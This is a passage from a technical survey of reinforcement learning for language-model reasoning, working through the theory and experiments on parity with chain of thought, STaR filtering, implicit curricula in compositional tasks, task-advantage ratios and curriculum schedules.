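Greedy decoding can do worse than this. Long solutions always start with $x_1$, while short answers look like coin tosses to the model, so the first token is $x_1$ with probability $(1+p_{\text{cot}})/2$. This is always above one half, and greedy decoding picks $x_1$. The model then continues the long solution with probability

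$$\frac{p_{\text{cot}}}{(1+p_{\text{cot}})/2}=\frac{2p_{\text{cot}}}{1+p_{\text{cot}}}$$

and stops with probability $(1-p_{\text{cot}})/(1+p_{\text{cot}})$. Stopping is the likelier option whenever $p_{\text{cot}}<1/3$. At $p_{\text{cot}}=0.25$ the split is 60% to 40%, so greedy decoding returns the first input bit as its answer, which is right half the time.

Theorem 1 proves all this for a simple model with a separate linear predictor for each output position. For any $p_{\text{cot}}$ between 0 and 3/4, stochastic gradient descent comes within order $\varepsilon$ of the probabilities above after a number of steps polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/p_{\text{cot}}$. Greedy decoding then performs at chance if $p_{\text{cot}}<1/3$ and perfectly if $p_{\text{cot}}>1/3$.

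The first predictor in this model is a linear function of the input bits, so it can't represent their product, however much data it is trained on. A small transformer can represent the product and fails only for lack of samples. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that transformers need exponentially many samples. The evidence for that comes from experiments and from separate lower bounds, such as the one in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), which assumes slightly inaccurate gradients.

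### How filtering makes long solutions common

For the reinforcement learning stage, Tsilivis and colleagues analyse STaR, which runs rejection fine-tuning in rounds, each time sampling from the model the previous round produced.

Suppose only 1% of the training sequences are long. Of 1,000 samples from the pre-trained model, about 10 are long and correct. The other 990 are guesses, of which about 495 are right. Filtering leaves about 505 responses, about 2% of them long. The model trains on these and learns to write long solutions about 2% of the time before the next round.

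| Rounds completed | Share of long solutions | Long responses kept per 1,000 | Short responses kept per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 | 495 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 20 | 490 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 39 | 481 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 75 | 463 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 139 | 430 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 244 | 378 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 393 | 304 |

After six rounds the share has passed one third, and greedy decoding switches to the long form and answers every input correctly.

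In general, if $p_n$ is the share of long solutions after $n$ rounds, then

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{p_n}{p_n+(1-p_n)/2}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}}=2\,\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}.$$

The odds of a long solution double each round, because the filter keeps every long solution but only half of the guesses. A share of one third corresponds to odds of one half, so training needs slightly more than $\log_2\frac{1-p_{\text{cot}}}{2p_{\text{cot}}}$ rounds. If one sequence in a million is long, 19 rounds are enough. Theorem 2 allows for small errors in each round and still gives a round count of order $\log\frac{1-p_{\text{cot}}}{p_{\text{cot}}}$.

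Even when long solutions are exponentially rare, with $p_{\text{cot}}=2^{-d}$, the formula gives only about $d$ rounds. But the model would need around $2^d$ samples to produce a single long solution in the first round, and about as many training sequences to see one in pre-training. The theorem therefore guarantees success in polynomial time only if $p_{\text{cot}}$ shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/d$. Even then, the bound on the number of steps is very large. It includes a factor of $d^9$, which is about $2\times10^{15}$ for $d=50$, and Tsilivis and colleagues call their step counts very pessimistic.

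In the proof, a long response earns a reward of 1 only if every running product is correct, and a short response earns 1 if its answer is correct. Each response gets a single score, but that score depends on the intermediate steps, so this isn't an outcome reward. The experiments use this reward and a true outcome reward, which checks only the last token before the end marker. The two rewards should behave almost identically once the model has learned the long form, since nearly all of its long responses are then correct throughout. They can differ if reinforcement learning starts before that.

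### Experiments on 50 bits

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 50-bit parity, with 256 fresh sequences per step for 50,000 steps, or 12.8 million sequences. At $p_{\text{cot}}=0.75$ the model quickly learned to answer correctly. At $p_{\text{cot}}=0.25$ greedy decoding was still no better than chance at the end of the run, and its typical answer was one token long. In similar runs on 25 bits, training began to succeed at about $p_{\text{cot}}=1/3$, as the theory predicts.

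They then trained the $p_{\text{cot}}=0.25$ models with reinforcement learning. Greedy accuracy rose almost immediately from chance to 100%, and response length grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO and REINFORCE used 64 sequences per update and STaR used 3,200 per round, so the whole stage used a tiny fraction as much data as pre-training. This speed fits the theory, in which one round of filtering raises the share of long solutions from 25% to 40%. All three algorithms worked at most sampling temperatures and with both rewards, but STaR became unstable when it combined a high temperature with the last-token reward.

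Reinforcement learning can fail if it starts too early. From some early checkpoints, GRPO made the responses longer but not correct. With $p_{\text{cot}}=0.05$, none of the algorithms worked reliably when started after 20,000 steps of pre-training, and all of them succeeded more often when started after 50,000. This is probably because the early models hadn't yet learned to compute the running products, so their long responses were no more accurate than their guesses.

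How early in pre-training reinforcement learning can work seems to depend heavily on the data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints of a language model and found it effective very early in pre-training. On harder problems, the composition of the pre-training data mattered more than model size.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to measure how the advantage over pre-training grows with the number of bits. For inputs of 6 to 12 bits, the gap in samples seemed to grow exponentially. This is weak evidence about larger inputs. There are only 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, so each appears about 6,000 times in a run of 25.6 million sequences, the longest they allowed, and a model could memorise the answers. Only one of the three 12-bit runs succeeded without reinforcement learning, so the estimate for that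 size comes from a single run.

### Multiplication and the Llama tests

Multiplication of two 5-digit numbers gives a sharper contrast, because a guess is almost never right. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples showed the full working. Greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pre-training and rose rapidly once GRPO began, if the checkpoint had already made some progress on the task. In some of the multiplication runs, accuracy under ordinary sampling had jumped to about $p_{\text{cot}}$ before any reinforcement learning. On the hardest version, with 7-digit numbers and full working in only a tenth of the examples, the model never learned to produce the working during pre-training, and reinforcement learning failed too.

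They then tested Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned the model on half of the training problems, keeping the working in only 5% of them, and ran GRPO on the other half. Fine-tuning alone levelled off below the accuracy of a model trained with all the working. GRPO reached that accuracy quickly, even when it started from the checkpoint after one pass through the data.

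The paper prints some of the responses. At the first GRPO step from that checkpoint, only one of 32 attempts at a problem worked through it at any length, and that attempt got the answer wrong. The one attempt that earned full marks consisted of "could not solve the problem" followed by a guess that happened to be right. About 100 steps later, most responses to another problem were long and correct.

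The Llama model kept improving after it matched the fully supervised model, and its responses eventually stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that by then it was drawing on its original pre-training. In runs with no worked steps in the fine-tuning data, two checkpoints still learned to solve the problems, without their responses getting longer.

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, they used instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Checkpoints trained with less working again gained the most from GRPO relative to their starting points, and their responses grew longer. But they believe these models had already trained heavily on MATH before release, and some of the new responses looked quite unlike the fine-tuning examples. The reward in both Llama tests also gave partial credit for correct formatting and for a correct answer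 in the wrong place. The MATH runs are harder to interpret than the GSM8K runs, which support the proposed mechanism fairly well.

### Why responses get longer

The parity experiments show that responses can grow longer during training even when the task doesn't need the extra computation, since a small transformer could represent the answer in one step. Long responses become more common because they are more often correct. This is another possible explanation for the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training, which people often attribute to hard problems needing more computation.

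This predicts that response length will fall when shorter responses do better. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the response length of one vision-language model grew or collapsed depending on the training data. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median responses of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during training, possibly because shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps after its token limit was doubled to 16,000, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%.

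The training loss can also lengthen responses without improving them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a small model with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, on four problems it never solved. Every response received the same negative reward, and the loss fell as responses grew. PPO averages the loss over the tokens of a response, so lengthening a wrong answer reduces the penalty per token. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO gave longer responses mainly because its incorrect ones grew, while the correct ones stayed about the same length.

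Diluted penalties can't fully explain why responses grow longer on parity, because STaR discards wrong answers instead of penalising them, and its responses grow too. In real training runs, diluted penalties probably contribute to the growth, so longer responses alone are poor evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

### How far this goes beyond the base model

This result separates reinforcement learning from two of the four comparisons in the background section, greedy decoding and further next-token prediction on the same mixture, but not from repeated sampling. At $p_{\text{cot}}=0.25$, 16 samples from the pre-trained model include at least one full correct solution 99% of the time, and a checker that reads the chain would find it.

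A majority vote would work without the checker. Each sample gives the right answer with probability 62.5%, so the majority of 101 samples would be right more than 99% of the time. An even simpler fix is to forbid the model from stopping after its first token. Greedy decoding then writes $x_1$, then $x_1x_2$, and continues to the correct answer.

More supervised training would also work if someone first removed the short sequences from the data. Reinforcement learning does this filtering using only a reward, which is useful when nobody knows which training examples are the good ones. By the definition used here, though, reinforcement learning is only sharpening the base model in this case. The base model already gives a correct long solution a probability of about $p_{\text{cot}}$ on every input. Its likelihood quantile therefore never falls much below $p_{\text{cot}}$, and the barrier from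 the previous section doesn't arise. The theorem guarantees efficient learning only when $p_{\text{cot}}$ is at least inverse-polynomial in $d$, and in that case a polynomial number of samples from the base model would also contain a correct solution.

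## Composing known operations: how mixed difficulty carries learning to longer problems

The parity result relied on a base model that already wrote complete solutions. In *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead study a base model that can carry out any single operation but almost never combines the right ones on long problems. They prove that outcome rewards can still teach it to solve long problems if training mixes these with shorter ones. The model then progresses from easy to hard problems without anyone scheduling them, which they call an implicit curriculum. They later retitled the paper *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*.

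### Known operations, unknown order

Each problem gives a starting state and $L$ operations to apply in order, where $L$ is called the horizon. For example, if the starting state is three cards in the order ABC, and the operations are "swap the first two", "move the first card to the end" and "reverse the order", the state becomes BAC, then ACB, then BCA. The model writes down every state, but the outcome reward depends only on the last one.

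The theorems concern much larger sets of $d$ states, where exactly one operation leads from any state to any other. A blind guess at the final state is therefore right with probability $1/d$.

The model is a transformer with an attention layer followed by a second layer. At each step, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the listed operations. The second layer takes the current state and the weighted blend of operations, and outputs the next state. Huang and colleagues start with a second layer that performs any single operation almost perfectly, and keep it frozen. Training changes only the attention layer, which must learn a fixed rule for where in the prompt to find the operation for each step of the answer. At the start, it gives each of the $L$ listed operations a weight of $1/L$.

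If the correct operation has weight $a$ and the others share the rest equally, the model takes the correct step with probability

$$p=\frac{d^{\,Ca}}{d^{\,Ca}+(L-1)\,d^{\,C(1-a)/(L-1)}+(d-L)}.$$

The constant $C$ describes how strongly the frozen layer responds to an operation. The three terms in the denominator correspond to the correct operation, the other listed operations, and all remaining states.

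### The critical horizon

With uniform attention, each listed operation contributes $d^{C/L}$. When $L$ is smaller than $C$, this is larger than $d$, so the model nearly always applies one of the listed operations, though often the wrong one. When $L$ is well above $C$, the listed operations are outweighed by the other states, and the model guesses almost at random.

For example, with $d=1000$ and $C=4$, the untrained model gets each step right with probability 0.50 on two-step problems, 0.20 on four-step problems and 0.025 on eight-step problems. Its probability of getting the whole chain right is therefore 0.25, 0.0016 and about $2\times10^{-13}$, respectively. A blind guess at the final state is correct with probability 0.001, so almost every rewarded answer on eight-step problems is a lucky guess.

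Huang and colleagues prove that for horizons from 2 up to $C$, REINFORCE on problems of that one length succeeds in a number of updates polynomial in $d$. The trained model is almost always right, and its attention concentrates on the correct operation at every step. Beyond $2C$, they prove that as long as attention stays close to uniform, the success rate stays near $1/d$ and the gradient is at most of order $d^{-\Omega(L)}$, which is exponentially small in the horizon. (The theorems leave open what happens between $C$ and $2C$.)

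Supervised training on the intermediate states provably gets past this point for horizons up to any fixed power of $\log d$. Each step has its own loss, so the training signal for a step doesn't depend on the model getting all the others right.

These proofs use the exact expected gradient, but a real training run has to estimate it from samples. If training uses only long problems, sampling noise would swamp a gradient of $d^{-\Omega(L)}$, so the flat region is probably even harder to leave in practice.

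### From one length to the next

Now suppose training draws problems from several lengths with equal probability. The shortest length is $C$ steps, and each later length is $R$ times the one before, up to a maximum of $L_{\max}$.

All these lengths share one skill, and in this model the skill comes down to a single number. By symmetry, attention gives the matching operation one score and all the others another. If the difference between the two scores is $u$, the weight on the correct operation is

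$$a=\frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+L-1}.$$

Training on short problems raises $u$, which increases $a$ at every length. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's lower bound, by contrast, solving an easy prompt did not change the scores on hard prompts.

A longer list still dilutes attention. Huang and colleagues show that once the model has begun to favour the correct operation, the success rate at horizon $L$ is approximately $\frac1d+\left(1-\frac1d\right)\Delta^L$, and the gradient that increases $u$ is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the step accuracy minus the tiny probability of any one unlisted state. This gradient is small on problems that are too hard, where $\Delta^L$ is small, and on problems the model has already solved, where $1-\Delta$ is small.

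The table continues the illustration, with $u$ just large enough to put 90% of attention on the correct operation in four-step problems.

| Horizon | Attention on correct operation | Accuracy per step | Whole chain correct | Signal $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.99999998 | nearly 100% | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.999997 | nearly 100% | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| 36 | 0.44 | 0.994 | 80% | $5\times10^{-3}$ |
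| 108 | 0.20 | 0.20 | about $2\times10^{-75}$ | about $10^{-75}$ |

If the training mixture contains only lengths 4 and 108, the four-step problems must keep raising $u$ with a signal of $2\times10^{-8}$, which shrinks as $u$ grows. If the mixture also contains lengths 12 and 36, the 36-step problems provide a signal about 300,000 times stronger. Huang and colleagues call this a relay because each length still produces a useful gradient when the next one becomes learnable.

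Their theorems measure the wait between mastering one length, defined as a success rate of 99%, and making visible progress on the next, defined as 1%. For ratios that grow without bound as $d$ grows, Theorem 5.1 puts this wait at

$$\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right)d^{\,C-1}$$

updates, where $\eta$ is the step size. Once progress becomes visible, mastery follows within about $L_{\max}L_{k+1}/\eta$ updates, where $L_{k+1}$ is the new length and logarithms are left out. A plot of the success rate would therefore show a long plateau and then a jump, much like the delayed generalisation known as grokking in supervised learning. Learning doesn't stop during the plateau. The short problems continue to raise $u$ after their own success rate has reached its ceiling, but the effect on the long problems isn't visible yet.

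For ratios $R$ between 2 and some fixed constant, the power of $d$ falls from $C-1$ to at most $\frac{CR}{C+R}-1$ by Theorem 5.2. With $C=4$, the exponent is 3 in the plateau regime, at most 1 for $R=4$ and at most 1/3 for $R=2$. A smaller ratio means more lengths to learn, but their number grows only logarithmically, so the total time is still much shorter.

Both regimes take polynomial time, even for the longest problems. Large gaps in difficulty slow learning, but not exponentially, because the mixture always contains some problems whose gradient is at worst polynomially small. A polynomial number of samples should be enough to estimate such a gradient, although the theorems don't cover this.

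Whether training beats sampling from the base model depends on whether a solution needs a fully correct chain or only the correct final state. The base model reaches the correct final state of a long problem with probability about $1/d$, so around $d$ samples and a checker would find it. This takes far fewer attempts than training, but the chains behind such answers are almost always wrong. Sampling a fully correct chain takes exponentially many attempts, so the trained model has an advantage when the chain must be correct. As in the 20-step example, querying the base model one step at a time also solves the problem without training, in this case with $L$ queries.

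### Why wrong routes must rarely reach the right answer

An outcome reward teaches the right steps only if they appear more often in successful attempts than in others. In the proof, the gradient depends on the difference, at each step, between the probability that the model used the correct operation given that the final state was right and the probability that it uses that operation in general. This difference would shrink if wrong routes often led to the right state.

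Addition has many such routes. Adding 3, 5 and 7 gives the same total in any order, so we can't tell from the final answer which order the model used. Five different numbers can be added in 120 orders, all of them correct.

Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the operations form a non-abelian simple group. Non-abelian means that the order of operations can matter. Simple means that there is no coarser summary of the state that a model could track separately, such as whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. They also assume that, for any fixed horizon, applying the listed operations in the wrong order or with repetitions almost never leads to the correct final state when $d$ is large.

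For two operations, the only possible accident of this kind is that they commute. Two different operations from a group of $d$ commute with probability $(k-1)/(d-1)$, where $k$ is the number of conjugacy classes. The smallest non-abelian simple group consists of the rearrangements of five cards that take an even number of swaps. It has $d=60$ and $k=5$, so two different operations commute about 7% of the time. The probability is lower in larger non-abelian simple groups, while for addition it is 1.

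This guarantee does not hold for mathematics problems with few possible answers, such as those in the AIME competition. Huang and colleagues also point out that their problems differ only in length, while a harder problem in practice may need rarer skills, a different context, or planning and search.

### Experiments on addition and multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small model much like the one in the proofs. For convenience, they used addition modulo 96, which violates the theory's assumption that the order of operations matters. They argue that this has little effect at the problem lengths they used. The positions also change from problem to problem, which should make it hard to consistently apply an attention rule that merely shuffles the operations.

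When trained on only one problem length, the model learned 5-step problems almost perfectly but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step problems. When trained on a mixture of all three, it learned them one after another. When trained on a mixture of 5-step and 35-step problems, its success on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout the run. These results clearly support the relay, since the model learned 15-step problems only when the mixture included 5-step ones. They support Theorem 5.1 less strongly, because the run with a large gap between lengths produced the plateau but never the jump.

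They then trained two language models with GRPO to multiply two $N$-digit numbers. The reward required an exact match, each prompt got 8 attempts, and training lasted 1,000 updates. When trained on a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates for 3 and 4 digits, but stayed at zero throughout training for 5 digits. Qwen3-4B-Base learned 4, 5 and 6 digits, each in a separate run, and generalized to problems of up to 9 digits.

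| Model | Small gaps | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 digits | 3, 6, 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 digits | 4, 10, 18 digits |

With small gaps, the models learned the lengths in order of difficulty, and accuracy on the longest rose clearly above zero. With large gaps, accuracy on the second length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

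The comparison is fairest for the smaller model, because both mixtures end at 9 digits. The mixture with small gaps even has fewer 9-digit problems, one in seven prompts instead of one in three. For the larger model, the mixture with large gaps also ends in a much harder problem, so the 18-digit result is weak evidence about the effect of gap size. Digit counts understate the gaps, because long multiplication of two $N$-digit numbers takes $N^2$ single-digit products. Going from 3 to 4 digits multiplies this work by 1.8, and going from 3 to 6 multiplies it by 4.

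These runs measure the accuracy of greedy decoding, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score of zero on 5-digit problems doesn't show how many samples it would need to find a correct product.

### When a correct step pays off

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, build a more general theory on the same comparison between successful attempts and all attempts. In their setup, a solution has $S$ steps, and at each step the model picks one of several fixed operations, which writes the next token. The probability of picking each operation depends on the step but not on the prompt. Training uses only successful attempts.

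For operation $j$ at step $s$, they define the task-advantage ratio

$$\rho_{s,j}=\frac{\Pr(\text{success}\mid j\text{ picked at step }s)}{\Pr(\text{success}\mid j\text{ not picked at step }s)}.$$

If this ratio is positive, the expected change in the operation's score (its logit) is

$$\eta\gamma^2\,\Pr(j\mid\text{success})\,\big(1-\Pr(j)\big)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of the model. By Bayes' rule, this equals $\eta\gamma^2\left[\Pr(j\mid\text{success})-\Pr(j)\right]$. Suppose the model picks an operation half the time, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 30% without it. The ratio is 2. The operation appears in two thirds of successful attempts, so training makes it more likely. If the ratio were below 1, training would suppress the operation, even if it was the correct one.

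Barzilai and colleagues prove that RLVR recovers the correct chain if, at every step, the correct operation has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ and every wrong operation a ratio below 1. This has to hold for the base model and for every policy that picks the correct operations at least as often as the base model does. To reach a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$, training then needs on the order of

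$$\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)\frac{S^2\log\!\big(S/\min(\varepsilon,p_0)\big)}{\min(\varepsilon,p_0)^2}$$

updates, where $p_0$ is the base model's lowest probability of picking the correct operation at any step. The number of steps enters only as a square, even though the probability of sampling the whole correct chain may be as low as $p_0^S$.

The ratio also helps explain the relay. In Huang and colleagues' task with $d=1000$ and 20 steps, the ratio is about 1.002 if the model gets each of the other steps right half the time. A correct pick barely helps because the rest of the chain almost always goes wrong anyway. At a step accuracy of 0.8, the ratio is about 15. Training on shorter problems raises step accuracy, which makes correct steps in the long problem worth reinforcing.

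Barzilai and colleagues assume that training keeps sampling until it has enough successes, and their bound counts only the updates, not the failed attempts. In one of their examples, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by a factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\alpha$ is 1 however long the chain is, so the number of updates grows only quadratically. But if the base model picks correctly half the time at each step, it succeeds on an $S$-step chain with probability $0.75^S$. That is about once in 315 attempts for 20 steps, and once in about $3\times10^{12}$ for 100 steps. The number of attempts needed to find the first success still grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so something like the shorter problems in the relay is still necessary.

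Parity has the opposite difficulty. In Barzilai and colleagues' version, the model reads $d$ bits and has to learn which of them count towards the answer. A single wrong decision makes the answer right only half the time, so half of all attempts succeed, but these successes carry almost no information about any one decision. When the model starts from uniform choices, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, and the number of updates in the bound is exponential in $d$.

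### Rewarded shortcuts

Training can also converge to the wrong chain. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for a two-step problem in which the model writes 1 or 2 at each step. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The checker always accepts the answer 1, 1, but it accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1, so writing 2 twice is a shortcut that works half the time.

Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, the attempt succeeds when it also writes 1 at the other, which has probability $p$. If it writes 2, the attempt succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for the correct operation is

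$$\rho=\frac{2p}{1-p},$$

which is above 1 only if $p>1/3$. With very large batches, a base model that starts above one third converges to a success rate of 100%, and one that starts below it converges to 50%.

A base model with $p=0.3$ is in the range where reinforcement learning makes it worse at prompt 2. Before training, it writes the correct chain in 9% of its samples, so 50 samples contain a correct answer 99% of the time. After enough training, it hardly ever solves the prompt, even though repeated sampling from the base model would have solved it easily.

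The failure happens because the two prompts share their choices. Training on prompt 2 alone would learn the correct chain from any starting point, because only that chain earns a reward. On prompt 1 the shortcut earns the same reward as the correct chain, and from a starting point below one third, its successes there outweigh the correct chain's successes on both prompts. The sharing that transfers skill from short problems to long ones in the relay can therefore also transfer a shortcut. A language model that can tell the two prompts apart could keep the shortcut for prompt 1 and still learn the correct chain for prompt 2.

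The result also depends on how training collects successes. The calculation pools successful attempts from both prompts, as ordinary REINFORCE does, so the easier prompt has more influence on the update. If training instead resampled each prompt until it succeeded once, half the batch would come from prompt 2 and contain only correct chains, and the expected update would favour the correct operation for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

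Other analyses find related failures with different causes. In a three-action example in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), training with groups of two samples first reinforces a common action with a mediocre reward and misses a rare but better one. More samples would make the rare action easier to notice, but training favors the two-step shortcut even with unlimited samples. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar tipping point for checkers that make mistakes, beyond which training drives accuracy to zero. The checker's quality decides the outcome there, whereas in Barzilai and colleagues' example the checker and the problem stay the same, and the base model alone determines whether training finds the correct chain.

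## Ordered training problems: from exponential to polynomial cost

In the previous section's mixtures, models moved from short problems to long ones without anyone setting the order. A trainer can also set the order by hand, or an algorithm can pick problems based on what the model currently gets wrong. Theorems show exponential savings for both approaches, but the savings are of different kinds. A hand-set order keeps the amount of training needed from growing exponentially with the number of steps in a problem, while automatic selection makes it grow much more slowly as the target error shrinks.

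### A hidden path through the input

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the model must find a hidden path. From an input of $d$ tokens, the model must pick $k$ in the right order, update a running result after each pick, and then stop. The path is the same for every input. In the parity version, the input is $d$ random bits and the path is a secret set of $k$ positions. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 7, the correct chain of thought is bit 2, then the parity of bits 2 and 5, then the parity of all three.

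The model is a small transformer. Its attention layer picks the next position, and a second layer updates the result. The second layer already works perfectly and stays frozen. The base model picks uniformly among the positions allowed at each step, so each correct pick has a probability of order $1/d$. Stopping at the right moment also has a probability of order $1/d$. The base model therefore writes the whole correct chain with a probability of order $d^{-(k+1)}$, which is about one in 100,000 for $d=10$ and $k=4$, ignoring constants.

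The outcome reward depends only on the last result before the model stops. In the parity version, as in Barzilai and colleagues' parity example, about half of all attempts therefore earn a reward, and almost all of the rewarded attempts followed a wrong path.

### Two schedules

The depth-increasing schedule first cuts the model off after one pick and rewards it if the first running result is correct. It then allows two picks and checks the second running result, and so on. The hint-decreasing schedule first gives the model the correct chain up to the last decision, then gives one step less at each later stage until the model writes everything itself. Counting the decision to stop, both schedules have $k+1$ stages.

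By Theorem 2, a learner trained on the full task from the start needs at least on the order of $d^{2k+2}$ samples if it takes a single large gradient step using only final-answer rewards. With either schedule and one gradient step per stage, it needs at most on the order of $(k+1)d^2$. For $d=10$ and $k=4$, these bounds are $10^{10}$ and 500 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The gap in cost comes from how hard it is to tell a correct first pick from a wrong one. After a wrong pick, the attempt earns a reward half the time. A correct pick improves on this only if every later decision is also correct, which has a probability of order $d^{-k}$. The model also makes the correct pick in only about one attempt in $d$, so the signal in the gradient is of order $d^{-(k+1)}$. Detecting an average difference of size $\Delta$ in noisy data takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or $d^{2k+2}$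 here. Under a schedule, the model faces one unlearned decision at a time, so a correct pick always earns a reward, while a wrong one earns it half the time. The signal is then of order $1/d$, and $d^2$ samples per stage are enough.

Without a schedule, the task-advantage ratio that Barzilai and colleagues use is about 1.0001 for the correct first pick when $d=10$ and $k=4$. With a schedule, it is 2.

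Bu and colleagues also state a general version. If learning a task directly takes $C^L$ work, and $L$ intermediate stages exist that take about $C$ each, then learning them in order takes only $LC$. The arithmetic is simple, but showing that a task has such stages is difficult. They apply the same idea to the exploration algorithm of Foster and colleagues, which needs more samples as the coverage coefficient grows. If the best policy at each stage has a coverage coefficient of $C$ relative to the best policy of the stage before, the total number of samples again grows as $LC$. Foster and colleagues' lower bound still holds, but it now applies to each stage separately, because each stage starts from a better model and has its own reward.

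### What the schedules add besides order

The two learners in Theorem 2 differ in the number of updates as well as the order of the problems, since one makes a single update and the other makes $k+1$. Real training makes thousands of small updates, and partial progress on one decision strengthens the signal for the others. The theorem doesn't bound the cost of training on the full task with many small updates.

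The schedules also use information that final answers on hard problems don't directly provide. The depth-increasing schedule needs a checker for every intermediate result. This is close to a process reward, and it helps because the model can learn each step separately. The hint-decreasing schedule needs correct partial solutions. In this transformer, each step of the chain is marked with the position it came from, and the path is the same for every input, so the first hint already contains all $k$ secret positions. Supervised training on that one hint could probably teach the path directly.

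The intermediate checks make it possible to find the path efficiently without reinforcement learning. Theorem 3 describes a procedure that never updates the base model. It tries each candidate for the next position several times, cuts the chain off there, and keeps the candidate that passes the check most often. This finds the whole path with on the order of $(k+1)d^2$ reward queries and $(k+1)d^3$ sampled tokens, or 500 queries and 5,000 tokens in the example. According to Bu and colleagues, finding the path from final answers alone takes $d^{2k}$ queries, or $10^8$. Most of the exponential reduction in queries therefore comes from the extra checks, which help sampling from the base model as much as they help training.

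The lower bounds also don't cover stronger ways to use final answers. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible rate for parity is $d^k$, not $d^{2k+2}$. Their analysis covers plain gradient descent on the average reward, which can't compare one sample with another. It excludes Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve parity as linear equations, which finds the secret positions from slightly more than $d$ inputs and their answers. The $d^{2k}$ bound in Theorem 3 excludes it too.

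At $d=10$ and $k=4$, even brute force takes little compute, because there are only 210 ways to choose four positions out of ten. If a program checks each choice against the correct answers for 15 random inputs, then more than 99% of the time only the true set matches all 15. Each answer is a single bit, so one right-or-wrong reward reveals it, and the program needs 15 final-answer rewards. Final answers therefore contain more than enough information to find the path, and the $10^{10}$ in the theorem reflects how inefficiently one gradient step uses those rewards.

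### Simulations and a language model

Bu and colleagues simulated the one-step setting on parity. Both schedules reached high accuracy with very few samples.

| Input bits | Secret positions | Samples with a schedule | Samples without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 76 | 1,600,076 |
| 16 | 2 | 120 | 1,100,120 |
| 32 | 2 | 260 | over 32 million |

They also tried training with many small updates, using 8 bits, 3 secret positions and up to 1,000 steps of 256 samples each. Training was much faster with the schedules for all four optimisers they tested. Without a schedule, SGD and Muon still made slow progress, while Adam and AdamW made almost none. A full run used at most 256,000 samples, while the theorem's $d^{2k+2}$ is about 17 million here. The theorem omits constants, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the slow progress of SGD and Muon suggests that repeated small updates need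 fewer samples than a single large one.

The effect was far smaller in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), MATH, and Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks). The averages over the three tasks were as follows.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Hardest level, averaged over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3% | 37.2% | 2.3% |
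| GRPO without a schedule | 4.7% | 50.1% | 6.2% |
| Depth-increasing | 6.4% | 52.3% | 6.7% |
| Hint-decreasing | 5.7% | 52.1% | 8.3% |

The schedules helped most on Countdown. On MATH, the hint-decreasing schedule had a lower pass@1 than training without a schedule (4.3% against 7.0%). On Blocksworld, its pass@256 was 12.4%, slightly below the base model's 13.7%.

We should expect small differences here, because the run without a schedule drew evenly from all the training levels. Unlike the learner in Theorem 2, it had easy problems to learn from throughout. The experiment mostly compares an ordered set of problems with a mixture, and a mixture can produce a curriculum without a schedule. The hint-decreasing runs also included some supervised training on the hints, so their gains aren't due to reinforcement learning alone.

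### Letting mistakes choose the problems

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoTune, a method that selects problems from a fixed distribution according to the model's mistakes. It requires neither intermediate checks nor a ranking of problems by difficulty. AutoTune adapts boosting, a classical technique that combines many mediocre predictors into an accurate one by training each new predictor mostly on examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

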